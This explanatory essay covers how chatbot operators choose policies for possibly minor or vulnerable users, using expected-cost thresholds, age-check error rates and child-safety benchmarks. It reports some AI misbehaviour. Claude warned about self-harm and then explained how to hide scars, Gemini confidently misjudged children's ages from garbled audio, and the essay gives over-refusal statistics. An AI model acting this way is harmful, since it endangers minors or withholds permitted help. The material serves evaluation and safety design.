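- A digital wallet can hold a credential from a bank or government and prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing her name. A well-designed one also keeps the issuer from learning which services she uses.
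- An operator can start with the evidence it already has, ask for a selfie only if the result is uncertain, and ask for a document only if the selfie doesn't settle it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial calls this successive validation.

Each of these has limits. The Australian trial concluded that a face estimate is too uncertain to support a reusable credential, so a wallet still depends on an earlier document check. A teenager can borrow an unlocked phone that holds an adult's credential. Successive validation protects most people's documents but requires the operator to analyse everyone's behaviour first. Lueks and colleagues point out that, under European data protection law, a company that checks ages may need a parent's consent to handle a child's data, but it can't tell whether it needs consent until it has checked the child's age.

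The privacy critics' case is strongest against requiring identity documents from everyone, which would burden every adult to identify the minority of users who are minors, and would still miss a teenager using her father's account. Their case is weaker against acting on a plain statement such as "I'm 13", because the user volunteered it and the chatbot has already processed it.

Nobody can issue a credential for a state of mind, so crisis detection has no equivalent of the wallet. A model has to read the conversation to answer it, so the additional intrusion comes from storing its conclusions, applying them to later conversations or sharing them with other people. A person who expects her words to reach her parents or the police may stop confiding in the chatbot, and the operator would then lose its only evidence of her state of mind.

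## Choosing a policy when the audience is uncertain

Age checks and crisis detectors give the operator only a probability. The operator may conclude that a user has a 7% chance of being a minor, and must still choose which policy to apply to her. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer.

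### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the user is vulnerable. Under the standard policy, the operator risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Under the protected policy, it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the protected policy is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

The threshold for protecting a user as a minor depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss (treating a minor as an adult) is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm (treating an adult as a minor), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The operator should then protect a user who has a 7% chance of being a minor, even though she is very likely an adult.

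The same ratio determines which policy to give a user the operator knows nothing about. Minors account for 10% of the invented assistant's conversations, so there is a 10% chance that such a user is a minor, and she should get the protected policy until there is some evidence that she is an adult. An operator that gives unknown users the standard policy is implicitly treating a miss as less than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

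Crises are much rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, treating every unknown user as if they might be in crisis makes sense only if missing a crisis does more than about 670 times as much harm as a false alarm. So the operator has to rely mainly on what the user writes, or on rules that apply to everyone.

A classifier's score may also need correcting before it is used as p. If the classifier learned from equal numbers of minors and adults, its scores will be too high for traffic in which only one conversation in ten involves a minor. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, assuming that the minors and adults in the traffic are like those in the training data. For the assistant, a raw score of 31% corresponds to a real probability of about 4.8%. An operator that applied the 4.8% threshold to the raw score would be acting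 as if a miss were 180 times as bad as a false alarm.

### One million users

Suppose the assistant has 1 million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age prediction misclassifies 12% of the minors as adults, the rate reported for ChatGPT, and 5% of the adults as minors, a figure made up for this example. The standard policy then applies to 12,000 minors, and the protected policy applies to 45,000 adults, who make up about a third of the people on it.

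The table compares this with three alternatives, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20. The error rates in the last row are also invented.

| Approach | Minors on the standard policy | Adults on the protected policy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy for everyone | 100,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Protected policy for everyone | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Age prediction (12% misses, 5% false alarms) | 12,000 | 45,000 | 285,000 |
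| Age prediction with a lower threshold (6% misses, 12% false alarms) | 6,000 | 108,000 | 228,000 |

Lowering the threshold more than doubles the false alarms but still reduces the total harm from errors, because each miss it prevents adds 10.5 false alarms and the operator was willing to accept up to 20.

### How misses limit the standard policy

A low total cost doesn't guarantee that minors are safe enough. The operator earlier set tolerable rates of 2 severe errors per million conversations for adults and 4 per 100 million for minors. Suppose the standard policy exactly meets the first target and the protected policy exactly meets the second. Since 12% of minors get the standard policy, the rate for minors as a whole is

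0.88 × 0.00000004 + 0.12 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.00000028

The rate of severe errors for minors is about 2.8 in 10 million, seven times their target. Nearly 90% of it comes from minors the operator failed to recognise, so improving the protected policy would barely help. Even if that policy never produced a severe error, meeting the minors' target would require the standard policy's rate to be below about 3.3 in 10 million, a sixth of the adults' target. Alternatively, the operator could meet the minors' target by leaving the standard policy unchanged, eliminating severe errors from the protected policy and reducing the share of minors it fails to recognise to 2%.

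The calculation assumes that missed minors behave like other minors, and they may not. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that young people quickly learn to imitate adult language. A teenager who hides her age to get round a restriction probably asks riskier questions than one who doesn't. If missed minors encountered severe errors at three times the standard policy's usual rate, the rate for all minors would be about 19 times their target. But Lueks and colleagues note that age estimation tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, so many missed minors may be close to 18. A 17-year-old may be in less danger than a 13-year-old.

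Letting users repeat an age check also raises the miss rate. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to AI models that process audio directly. With background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly judged the child to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. But when the researchers queried it 27 times about each child, 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. No child passed in a majority of the answers. An operator should therefore require several consistent results before applying the standard policy.

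### Protecting by default

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, committed OpenAI to giving users the under-18 version of ChatGPT "if there is doubt" about their age. OpenAI repeated the commitment when it launched age prediction in January 2026. Its 2025 Teen Safety Blueprint extends the default to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, who have no account history to base a prediction on. OpenAI may not have applied this default right away, because heise online's *Youth protection* reported that teenagers who weren't logged in got no protective measures at that time.

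The default used when an age check gives no answer can matter more than the check's accuracy. Stewart and colleagues compare a "fail-safe" system, which treats the user as a child when the model gives no answer, with a "fail-open" system, which treats the user as an adult. On six-second clips of children aged about 8 to 11, GPT-4o Audio Preview often refused to answer. It placed the child over 13 in 42.5% of the answers it gave. With refusals included, the error rate was 14.7% under fail-safe and 80.1% under fail-open. Its successor refused every age question in another set of recordings, so its error rate was 0% under fail-safe and 100% under fail-open. Since all the speakers were children, the experiment can't show how many adults a fail-safe system would restrict.

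A default also helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty. At one stage, a software fault garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini. The model reported no problem and confidently estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties, so even a fail-safe system would have accepted those answers.

### Asking the user

Asking whether the user is a minor is a third option between the two policies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's rule, which statisticians have used to study such options since 1970. Under this rule, if declining to decide is a fifth as bad as a mistake, a system should decide only when it is more than 80% sure. The range shifts when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and asking is a fifth as bad as a false alarm and always gets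 a true answer. The operator should then ask whenever the chance that the user is a minor is between 1% and 80%.

Some teenagers lie about their age, though. If half of minors claim to be adults when asked, an unknown user who says she is an adult still has a 5.3% chance of being a minor. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so her answer shouldn't change the policy. Asking is still useful when a user truthfully says she is 15, because the assistant can then fit its reply to her age.

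In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, testers posed as users aged 13 to 17. Claude repeatedly asked their age early in conversations. When they avoided the question, it sensibly assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its answers. But it asked only sometimes in response to similar prompts, and starting a new chat cleared whatever it had concluded. A user's false claim to be an adult could also be saved in her profile and might affect many later answers. The tests ended in February 2026, so they don't cover Anthropic's newer models.

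### Everyone who might send the message

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, published in its current form in January 2026. The constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, then choosing the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. In the threshold formula, refusing because of one sender in a million means treating a harmful answer as about a million times as bad as a needless refusal.

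Those examples concern people who would hurt others, but the method also works when the sender is the one at risk. Suppose 1,000 people ask the assistant for a fasting schedule, and 100 of them are minors. The table gives invented values for the harm done by each of five replies, again measured in false alarms.

| Reply | Cost per adult | Average cost per minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
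| Ask about age, when half of minors lie | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1,100 |
| Protected reply, with no advice on how to fast | 1 | 0 | 900 |
| General advice and warning signs, but no schedule | 0.3 | 2 | 470 |
| Ask about age, when a tenth of minors lie | 0.1 | 2.1 | 300 |

Unless nearly all minors are honest, the partial answer is the best of these, although it isn't the ideal reply for either group. It keeps that advantage only if it leaves out the dangerous part. Common Sense Media found that Claude often gave a clear warning and then undermined it with instructions. In one case it warned about self-harm and then explained how to conceal the scars. If each minor's loss from a partial answer were 7 instead of 2, the partial answer would be worse than the protected reply.

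Under the constitution, Claude should by default treat the user as a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. If explicit or implicit signs suggest the user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers, but it shouldn't assume a user's age from indirect or inconclusive evidence.

Whether weak evidence is enough to change the policy depends on how common minors are among the users. If 2% of the users of Anthropic's adults-only Claude app are minors, an unknown user there falls below the 4.8% threshold. A clue should then change the policy only if it is at least about two and a half times as common among minors as among adults, so the constitution's caution about weak evidence makes sense there. In a study app built on Claude, where half of the users might be minors, the same caution would lead Claude to miss far too many minors.

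Closing an account requires stronger evidence than giving a more careful answer. When a user of the Claude app gives an age under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Suppose losing an account harms an adult ten times as much as getting stricter answers. If missing a minor is still 20 times as harmful as giving an adult stricter answers, the threshold for acting rises from 4.8% to 33%. Common Sense Media criticised Claude for continuing to talk to testers after substantial evidence that they were teenagers, and recommended that it refuse to engage or end the chat. But ending the chat could also cut off someone in the middle of a crisis, so the operator has to weigh that risk before adopting the recommendation.

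### Restricting topics, or everyone

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on the subject. Elkan makes a similar point about card fraud, where the cost of approving a bad payment rises with its size. A minor who asks about algebra isn't harmed by getting the adult answer, so there is no reason to restrict it, however likely she is to be a minor. For a fasting schedule, missing a minor might do 20 times as much harm as restricting an adult. For a method of suicide, it might do 1,000 times as much, so the system should give the protected answer whenever the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 0.1%, which is the case for almost every unknown user.

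Restricting only the dangerous topics makes false alarms much less harmful, because an adult whom the operator mistakes for a teenager can still get full help with her taxes. The operator can also skip guessing users' ages in most conversations. But the system has to recognise when age matters, and it can fail at that too. Zhang and colleagues tested this step separately from detecting minors. After they revised the instructions, their system recognised 86% of the requests that called for an age judgement, up from about 72%. If a system recognised 86% of the relevant conversations with minors and identified the user as a minor in 90% of those, it would protect minors in only about 77% of the relevant conversations.

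On the most dangerous topics, an operator can avoid guessing users' ages by applying the same minimum restrictions to everyone. For example, Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, whoever sends them. Adults lose very little under such a rule because they have no legitimate need for the answers. The rule also lowers the standard policy's error rate, so it protects the 12,000 minors whom the age prediction misses.

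Altman prefers a different line for suicide in fiction. He wrote in his 2025 post that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing. This policy helps novelists, but it increases the harm each time the system mistakes a teenager for an adult.

A common minimum doesn't have to produce many refusals. Anthropic tested three of its late-2025 models on single messages it had written about suicide and self-harm. Each model responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of the clearly dangerous messages and refused at most 0.075% of the harmless ones. The models did less well in longer conversations, where Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

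Simply telling a model to be stricter is less promising. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different instructions and measured both how well each model separated unsafe requests from safe ones and how willing it was to refuse. The instructions mostly changed the willingness to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. If a model's ability to separate the requests stayed at a level typical of the study, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

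More specific instructions, such as to refuse whenever unsure, also increased refusals without reliably improving the models' judgement. This result comes mainly from ten open-weight models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of the three leading commercial models on no more than 30 requests. Still, an operator that adds a sentence to its instructions should expect more overrefusal as well as more safety. The choice of model affected how well the system separated safe from unsafe requests much more than the instructions did.

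### Can anyone compare these costs?

A teenager's injury and an adult's irritation have no obvious common unit, so a ratio of 20 between them may seem arbitrary. Elkan points out that costs can include things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but the operator has to measure them all from the same baseline. He criticises a well-known credit dataset for breaking this rule. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a loan to a good customer and 0 to refusing one to a bad customer, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal.

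An operator makes the same kind of mistake if it counts the useful answers that adults lose under the protected policy but ignores those that minors lose. The harm from a miss is the difference between how well a minor fares under the protected policy and how well they fare under the other one. If the protected policy withholds so much help that it does minors more harm than good, that difference is negative, and the operator should never use the policy.

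The invented figures also show what a ratio of 20 implies. The standard policy produces about 2 extra severe errors per million conversations with minors, and each error has a 0.005 chance of causing serious harm. That is one extra serious harm in about 100 million such conversations. At 20 to 1, the operator is treating that harm as equal to 2 billion conversations in which an adult gets stricter answers than she needs, or nearly two years of the assistant's conversations with adults. Some people will find this excessive, and the parents of an injured child probably won't, but the ratio at least gives them a specific trade-off to argue about.

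The operator often doesn't need an exact ratio. For an unknown user of the assistant, every ratio above 9 leads to the same default. Altman called asking some adults for identity documents a "worthy tradeoff" without giving a ratio, although he acknowledged that OpenAI's principles of safety, freedom and privacy were in conflict.

How much a false alarm harms an adult also depends on how easily they can correct it. OpenAI warns that age verification isn't available for every account. TechRadar quoted a user who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie, so a false alarm may mean that an adult like that loses the service.

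### Which adults get the false alarms

An average false alarm rate of 5% can hide much higher rates in a few groups. Suppose 100,000 of the 900,000 adult users are aged 18 to 20, and they receive 30,000 of the 45,000 false alarms. Then 30% of these young adults get the wrong policy, compared with fewer than 2% of older adults. TechRadar suggested that new accounts and late-night use may also cause false alarms, which would affect people who work night shifts.

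Using the same threshold for everyone can still produce different error rates across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups of 10,000 people whose scores are equally informative, but the first group contains more of the people the system is trying to identify (targets). At a common threshold of 50%, the system wrongly flags 26.7% of non-targets in the first group and 9.3% in the second. It misses 28.2% of targets in the first group and 52.6% in the second. For a chatbot that flags likely minors, this would mean wrongly flagging a larger share of adults who share a school's service with many minors, and missing a larger share of minors in a mostly adult group.

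Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% roughly equalises both error rates across the groups, but nearly triples the false alarms in the second group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing which errors to equalise according to what happens after a flag. Equal miss rates may matter most if a flag only triggers a second look, while equal false alarm rates matter more if it leads straight to detention. An age prediction that an adult can quickly correct is closer to the first case, but it moves towards the second if she has no suitable document or the face check works badly for people like her.

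Average accuracy is a poor guide to these burdens. The model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* was off by 2.94 years on average, but with a strict cutoff at an age limit of 60, it wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people. The paper recommends judging fairness by how often each group faces a false rejection or a manual review.

New York has started to regulate such errors on social media. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the state's final rules for its law on addictive feeds, released on July 28, 2026, set performance requirements for age checks. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, companies must have each method certified every year and tested for false positives, false negatives and inconclusive results. At least one method, and at least one way to appeal, must work without government identification. The rules don't cover chatbots,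 but an operator could publish the same three rates by age group, so a 19-year-old could see how likely the system is to treat her as a child.

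## Testing a system separately for each audience

An age check's error rates show which policy a user is likely to get, but not how safe that policy's answers are for someone like her. Most safety tests can't show this either, because they score answers the same way no matter who will read them.

### Judging an answer with the user in view

In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the same answers scored 5 for a generic user and 3 for a highly vulnerable one. The researchers began with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance. Language models picked the posts asking for advice and condensed them into questions that anyone might ask. Two researchers then chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without information about the user.

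The fictional user profiles came from people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in health care or financial advice. Each profile contained 14 facts about the user, such as income and debts. A highly vulnerable user had several problems that compounded one another, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme, or 72 in all.

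The judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with the profile and once without it. Each score reflected how likely the answer was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. The scores in the table are approximate.

| User's vulnerability | Judge without profile | Judge with profile, health | Judge with profile, finance |
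|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might help a model give safer answers. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version, professionals had ranked the facts by how important they were for safe advice. In the other, 100 regular chatbot users per theme had ranked the facts by how likely they would be to mention them.

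The extra facts helped highly vulnerable users most, but only raised their score from 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because the two rankings were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

The gap may remain because the models failed to use the facts they had, or because the answer depended on the other nine facts, which only the judge saw. An operator can find out which by also testing the model with the full profile. If the score rises to the generic level, the model needs to ask more questions; otherwise, asking won't be enough.

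No expert checked the judge. Kempermann and colleagues treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that it is reliable, but the same judge produced all six results, so any bias could appear in all of them, such as a tendency to give lower scores to any answer to a user whose life sounds difficult. The experiment also covered only single exchanges, without the memory that chatbots now have, and people may not disclose what they say they would.

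The scores also can't replace the error rate in the operator's forecast. An average of 3 could come from many slightly unsafe answers or from a mix of good and terrible ones. Each score also already reflects how likely the answer is to harm this particular user, so multiplying it by the harm probability would count her susceptibility twice.

### What child-safety benchmarks measure

Tests of chatbot safety for children usually fix the audience and vary the danger. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from collections designed to provoke chatbots into harmful answers and rewrote them as questions a child or teenager might ask. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures that occur before any explicit harm, such as a reply that deepens a child's dependence on the chatbot.

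| | Safe-Child-LLM | CAREBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 500, in 12 areas of risk |
| Who is asking | Children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17 | A child in 4 areas, someone who might harm a child in 8 |
| Grading | Six labels, from direct refusal to full compliance | A score from 1 to 5, which a cutoff turns into acceptable or unacceptable |
| Main result | Serious weaknesses across leading models of the time | Seven models failed on between 2% and 58% of prompts |
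| Overrefusal | Not the target, since the prompts are adversarial | Left out on purpose |

Safe-Child-LLM's six labels distinguish between kinds of refusal. Jiao and colleagues argue that a child may keep trying after a vague refusal, but is more likely to stop if she is told that something is dangerous and that she should ask an adult. The separate age groups are also useful, because younger children may stumble into a dangerous subject that teenagers seek out. But the tests included models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

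CAREBench is newer and covers more of the relationship between child and chatbot. Four of its twelve areas concern child users: treating AI as human, emotional dependency, using a chatbot as a therapist, and major mental illness. The other eight include grooming, impersonation and sextortion. A model could get a good overall score by refusing to help predators while encouraging a lonely child to confide only in it, so an operator testing its protected policy needs separate results for the four child-user areas. The other eight are more relevant to the standard policy, since the person asking will often be an adult.

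Neither benchmark's failure rate measures how often severe errors occur. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues explain that CAREBench measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer, not how bad the answer is. They left out overrefusal because developers' usual tests already penalise it. But those tests may assume an adult user, so a model could pass them and still refuse to tell a fifteen-year-old with diabetes how many carbohydrates are in her lunch.

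CAREBench did more than most benchmarks to check its grading. A clinical psychologist graded answers in three of the areas that concern mental health, a child-safety practitioner helped calibrate the grooming prompts, and 30 parents graded answers in most of the remaining areas. When a second parent regraded a sample covering 30 prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.525, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

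That much disagreement makes small differences between models hard to interpret. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable answers, a flawless model will appear to fail 2% of the time. Three models do CAREBench's routine grading, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote some of the graded answers. Using three judges reduces the effect of any bias GPT-5.4 has toward its own answers, but may not eliminate it.

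Krishna-Kumar and colleagues compare their benchmark with three others. MinorBench tests whether models refuse children's unsafe requests, and grew out of a case study of a chatbot in a middle school. SproutBench covers more stages of development and includes emotional dependency and privacy. YAIR classifies 78 types of risk to young people and tests whether a model can recognise a risk in a conversation, but not how the model would reply. An operator could use YAIR's approach to test a classifier and one of the others to test its chatbot.

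Safe-Child-LLM and CAREBench both grade an answer to a single prompt. That suits a request for a fasting schedule, but a child's dependence on a chatbot usually develops over many conversations. CAREBench can detect one reply that encourages dependence, but not the combined effect of fifty mildly affectionate replies that would each pass.

### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

OpenAI tests its models against its rules for teenagers, which are based on the Under-18 Principles, in six categories:

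- sexual content
- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance
- gore
- age-restricted goods and services, and dangerous challenges or activities

The prompts come from difficult cases in real use and include attempts to get around the rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in the category for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Among the cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol improved on its predecessor in all six and GPT-6 Luna in five. Luna's self-harm score fell, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

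OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, whereas it runs its main safety tests on the model alone. The results are therefore closer to what teenagers would see under the right policy, but they leave out teenagers whom the age prediction fails to identify as minors. Those teenagers accounted for most of the severe errors affecting minors in the worked example, so an operator should also run the same prompts under the standard policy.

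OpenAI warns that the scores, like those from its other tests on difficult prompts, don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. They are better suited to comparing two versions of a model, though a version may score higher because it refuses more. OpenAI raises this possibility about Luna's improved resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because Luna may also refuse more legitimate requests. The same could happen with the teenage tests, so an operator should also run a matching set of harmless questions from teenagers.

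Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. An operator that builds on these models has to repeat its audience tests with every upgrade, because a new model may be better for adults without being better for teenagers.

Outside testers can check parts of the product that a test of the model's answers can't cover. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that some other protections had worsened since launch. A reviewer who read only the chatbot's replies could have approved all of them without learning that new accounts weren't sending alerts to parents.

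The institute's results and OpenAI's don't directly contradict each other, because GPT-6 Astra may be safer than its predecessor on OpenAI's prompts while the whole product still fails on the institute's. The test of the whole product is more useful to a parent, but an operator needs both tests to find out which part to repair.

### Why an average hides dangerous medical answers

The best-known general test of systems for patients is OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer recommends emergency care when necessary. A separate version, HealthBench Professional, covers the kinds of tasks that clinicians use chatbots for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. The two versions contain different tasks, so the higher score doesn't mean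 that the model is safer for clinicians than for patients.

A HealthBench score combines safety with completeness. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI says the shorter answers covered fewer of the details in the criteria. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed were important, the score rose from 95.5 to 96.2. A patient can't tell from the lower HealthBench score whether the model left out a helpful explanation or a potentially life-saving warning.

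OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. On the main test, an answer loses about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. But a patient on several medications may need a long answer, so an operator should check separately whether the answers still include essential warnings.

An average over many answers can also conceal a few terrible ones. HealthBench therefore has a second measure, often called *worst-at-k*. The tester collects k answers to the same question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all the questions. Suppose two models answer the same question repeatedly:

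| Model | Usual score | Chance of a dangerous answer that scores 0 | Average score | Expected worst score in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 76 | 0% | 76 | 76 |
| Erratic | 80 | 5% | 76 | 35 |

The models have the same average score, but the erratic one has a 56% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 16 attempts, so its expected worst score is far lower. A patient usually asks once and can't tell whether the answer she got is a dangerous one. OpenAI uses a similar idea in some jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it withstands all of a set number of attacks.

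Worst-at-k is good at detecting unreliable answers but much less useful for very rare errors. If the erratic model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, its expected worst score in 16 answers would be 79.9, almost the same as its usual score of 80. The measure also averages across questions, so a model could fail every question about insulin and lose less than one point overall if those questions were 1% of the test. The operator therefore has to report results for important groups of patients separately, whichever score it uses.

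### Conversations with simulated users

Some dangerous replies appear only after a conversation has gone on for a while. A tester can replay a fixed transcript and grade the model's next answer, but the earlier replies aren't the model's own, so the transcript can't show how the user would have reacted to this model. OpenAI's tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm address this by simulating the user too. The simulated user is designed to put the model under pressure and responds to each of its answers, so the same starting point can lead to many different conversations.

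GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, while GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of messages comply and violations occur independently, about 39% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one violation. If violations cluster, fewer conversations contain one, but the users in those conversations may receive several in a row.

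An operator that counts severe errors per conversation should report both the share of conversations and the share of messages that contain one. It should also record when the first error occurs, because a system that fails after 40 messages may need a limit on session length or a reminder of the safety rules, while one that fails on the second message needs better basic behaviour.

An operator can run thousands of conversations with simulated users, but a simulated user may not behave like a person in crisis. It might state its intentions too plainly, or keep arguging when a real teenager would leave. Human testers can check for this by reading a sample of the simulated conversations and holding some of their own. A single conversation, however realistic, wouldn't reproduce the kind of harm alleged in the Raine case, which developed over months. To test for that, the operator has to run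 a series of conversations on the same simulated account with memory switched on.

### A testing procedure

The operator of the invented assistant can combine these methods. The operator first chooses user profiles based on who could be harmed, reusing those from the tolerance calculation and adding others, such as a healthy adult and a seventeen-year-old whom the system has mistaken for an adult. Kempermann and colleagues recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations, because testing every combination of user and question may be impossible. For each profile, the operator decides which facts the user mentions and gives the judge the full profile.

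Before running the test, the operator writes severity grades with examples for each profile. The table shows these grades and examples for a request for a fasting schedule.

| Answer | Healthy adult | Fifteen-year-old with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate schedule with warnings | Acceptable | Severe error |
| General risks of fasting, no schedule | Overrefusal | Acceptable, if it also offers help |
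| Refusal with no explanation | Overrefusal | Overrefusal |
| Schedule with several days of no food or water | Severe error | Severe error |

The grades describe what an answer could plausibly do to this person, and the operator separately estimates how often such an answer leads to harm.

Next, the operator collects answers from the product as users will encounter it, including its classifiers, memory and alerts. The operator should use many different prompts and try each one many times. Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts show how consistent the system is on those prompts, but single answers to 1,000 different prompts would reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar requests. The tests for each profile also need harmless requests, such as a teenager's question about fasting safely for Ramadan, so that the operator can count how many the system wrongly refuses.

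The report should show the worst group's result and the overrefusal rate beside the average. In the table, the operator compares its current system with a proposed update. All figures are invented and, for simplicity, exclude adults on the protected policy.

| Group | Share of traffic | Severe errors per 1,000 difficult prompts, current | Severe errors, update | Overrefusals per 1,000 harmless prompts, current | Overrefusals, update |
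|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other adults | 89.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Adults with a long-term illness | 0.9% | 15 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Minors on the protected policy | 8.8% | 2 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Minors on the standard policy | 1.2% | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 17 | 14 |

The update improves both averages, but it doubles severe errors among adults with a long-term illness, probably because it refuses them less often. The operator therefore has to find out whether it can keep the extra helpful answers without the extra dangerous ones. An operator that saw only the bottom row would release the update. The table also shows that minors on the protected policy get the most overrefusals, which a test of only dangerous prompts would miss.

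The worst group can look bad by chance, especially when the operator tests many groups. If 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 2% and the operator grades 100 answers for each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 5% or more. The operator should retest the worst group with new prompts before redesigning the system. If the answers are dangerous enough, the operator may reasonably restrict them while waiting for the result.

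Finally, the operator has to check the judge against experts who grade the answers without seeing its scores. Clinicians should grade the medical and mental health answers, and people who work with children should grade the answers to minors. Two experts should grade some of the same answers, because the judge can hardly be expected to match experts who disagree with each other.

When severe errors are rare, the judge's percentage agreement with experts isn't enough to show how well it detects them. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 10 severe errors, and the judge catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the other answers. It agrees with the experts about 99% of the time, yet only 9 of its 109 flags are correct. Experts can read all 109 and remove the false ones. The missed error is harder to find, since a random check of 500 unflagged answers has only about a 5% chance of including it.

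The operator can measure such misses by asking experts to write answers they agree are severe errors for each profile, then mixing these with ordinary answers. If the judge catches 47 of 50 for healthy adults but only 35 of 50 for thirteen-year-olds, it misses 6% of the adults' planted errors and 30% of the thirteen-year-olds'. The operator would then have to improve the judge, or have people grade the thirteen-year-olds' answers, before comparing the two groups.

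## Showing that an error is rare enough before and after release

Even with a perfect judge, an operator needs a very large test to show that severe errors are as rare as its tolerances require.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system makes a severe error with probability p in each of n independent conversations. The chance that it makes none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a test with no severe errors is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which limited what Utah could learn from a few hundred acne patients. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. In 100,000 sampled replies, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at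 least once.

Dividing 3 by the tolerable error rate gives the number of clean trials the invented assistant needs.

| | Ordinary adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable error rate | 2 in 1 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Trials needed with no severe errors | 1.5 million | 75 million |
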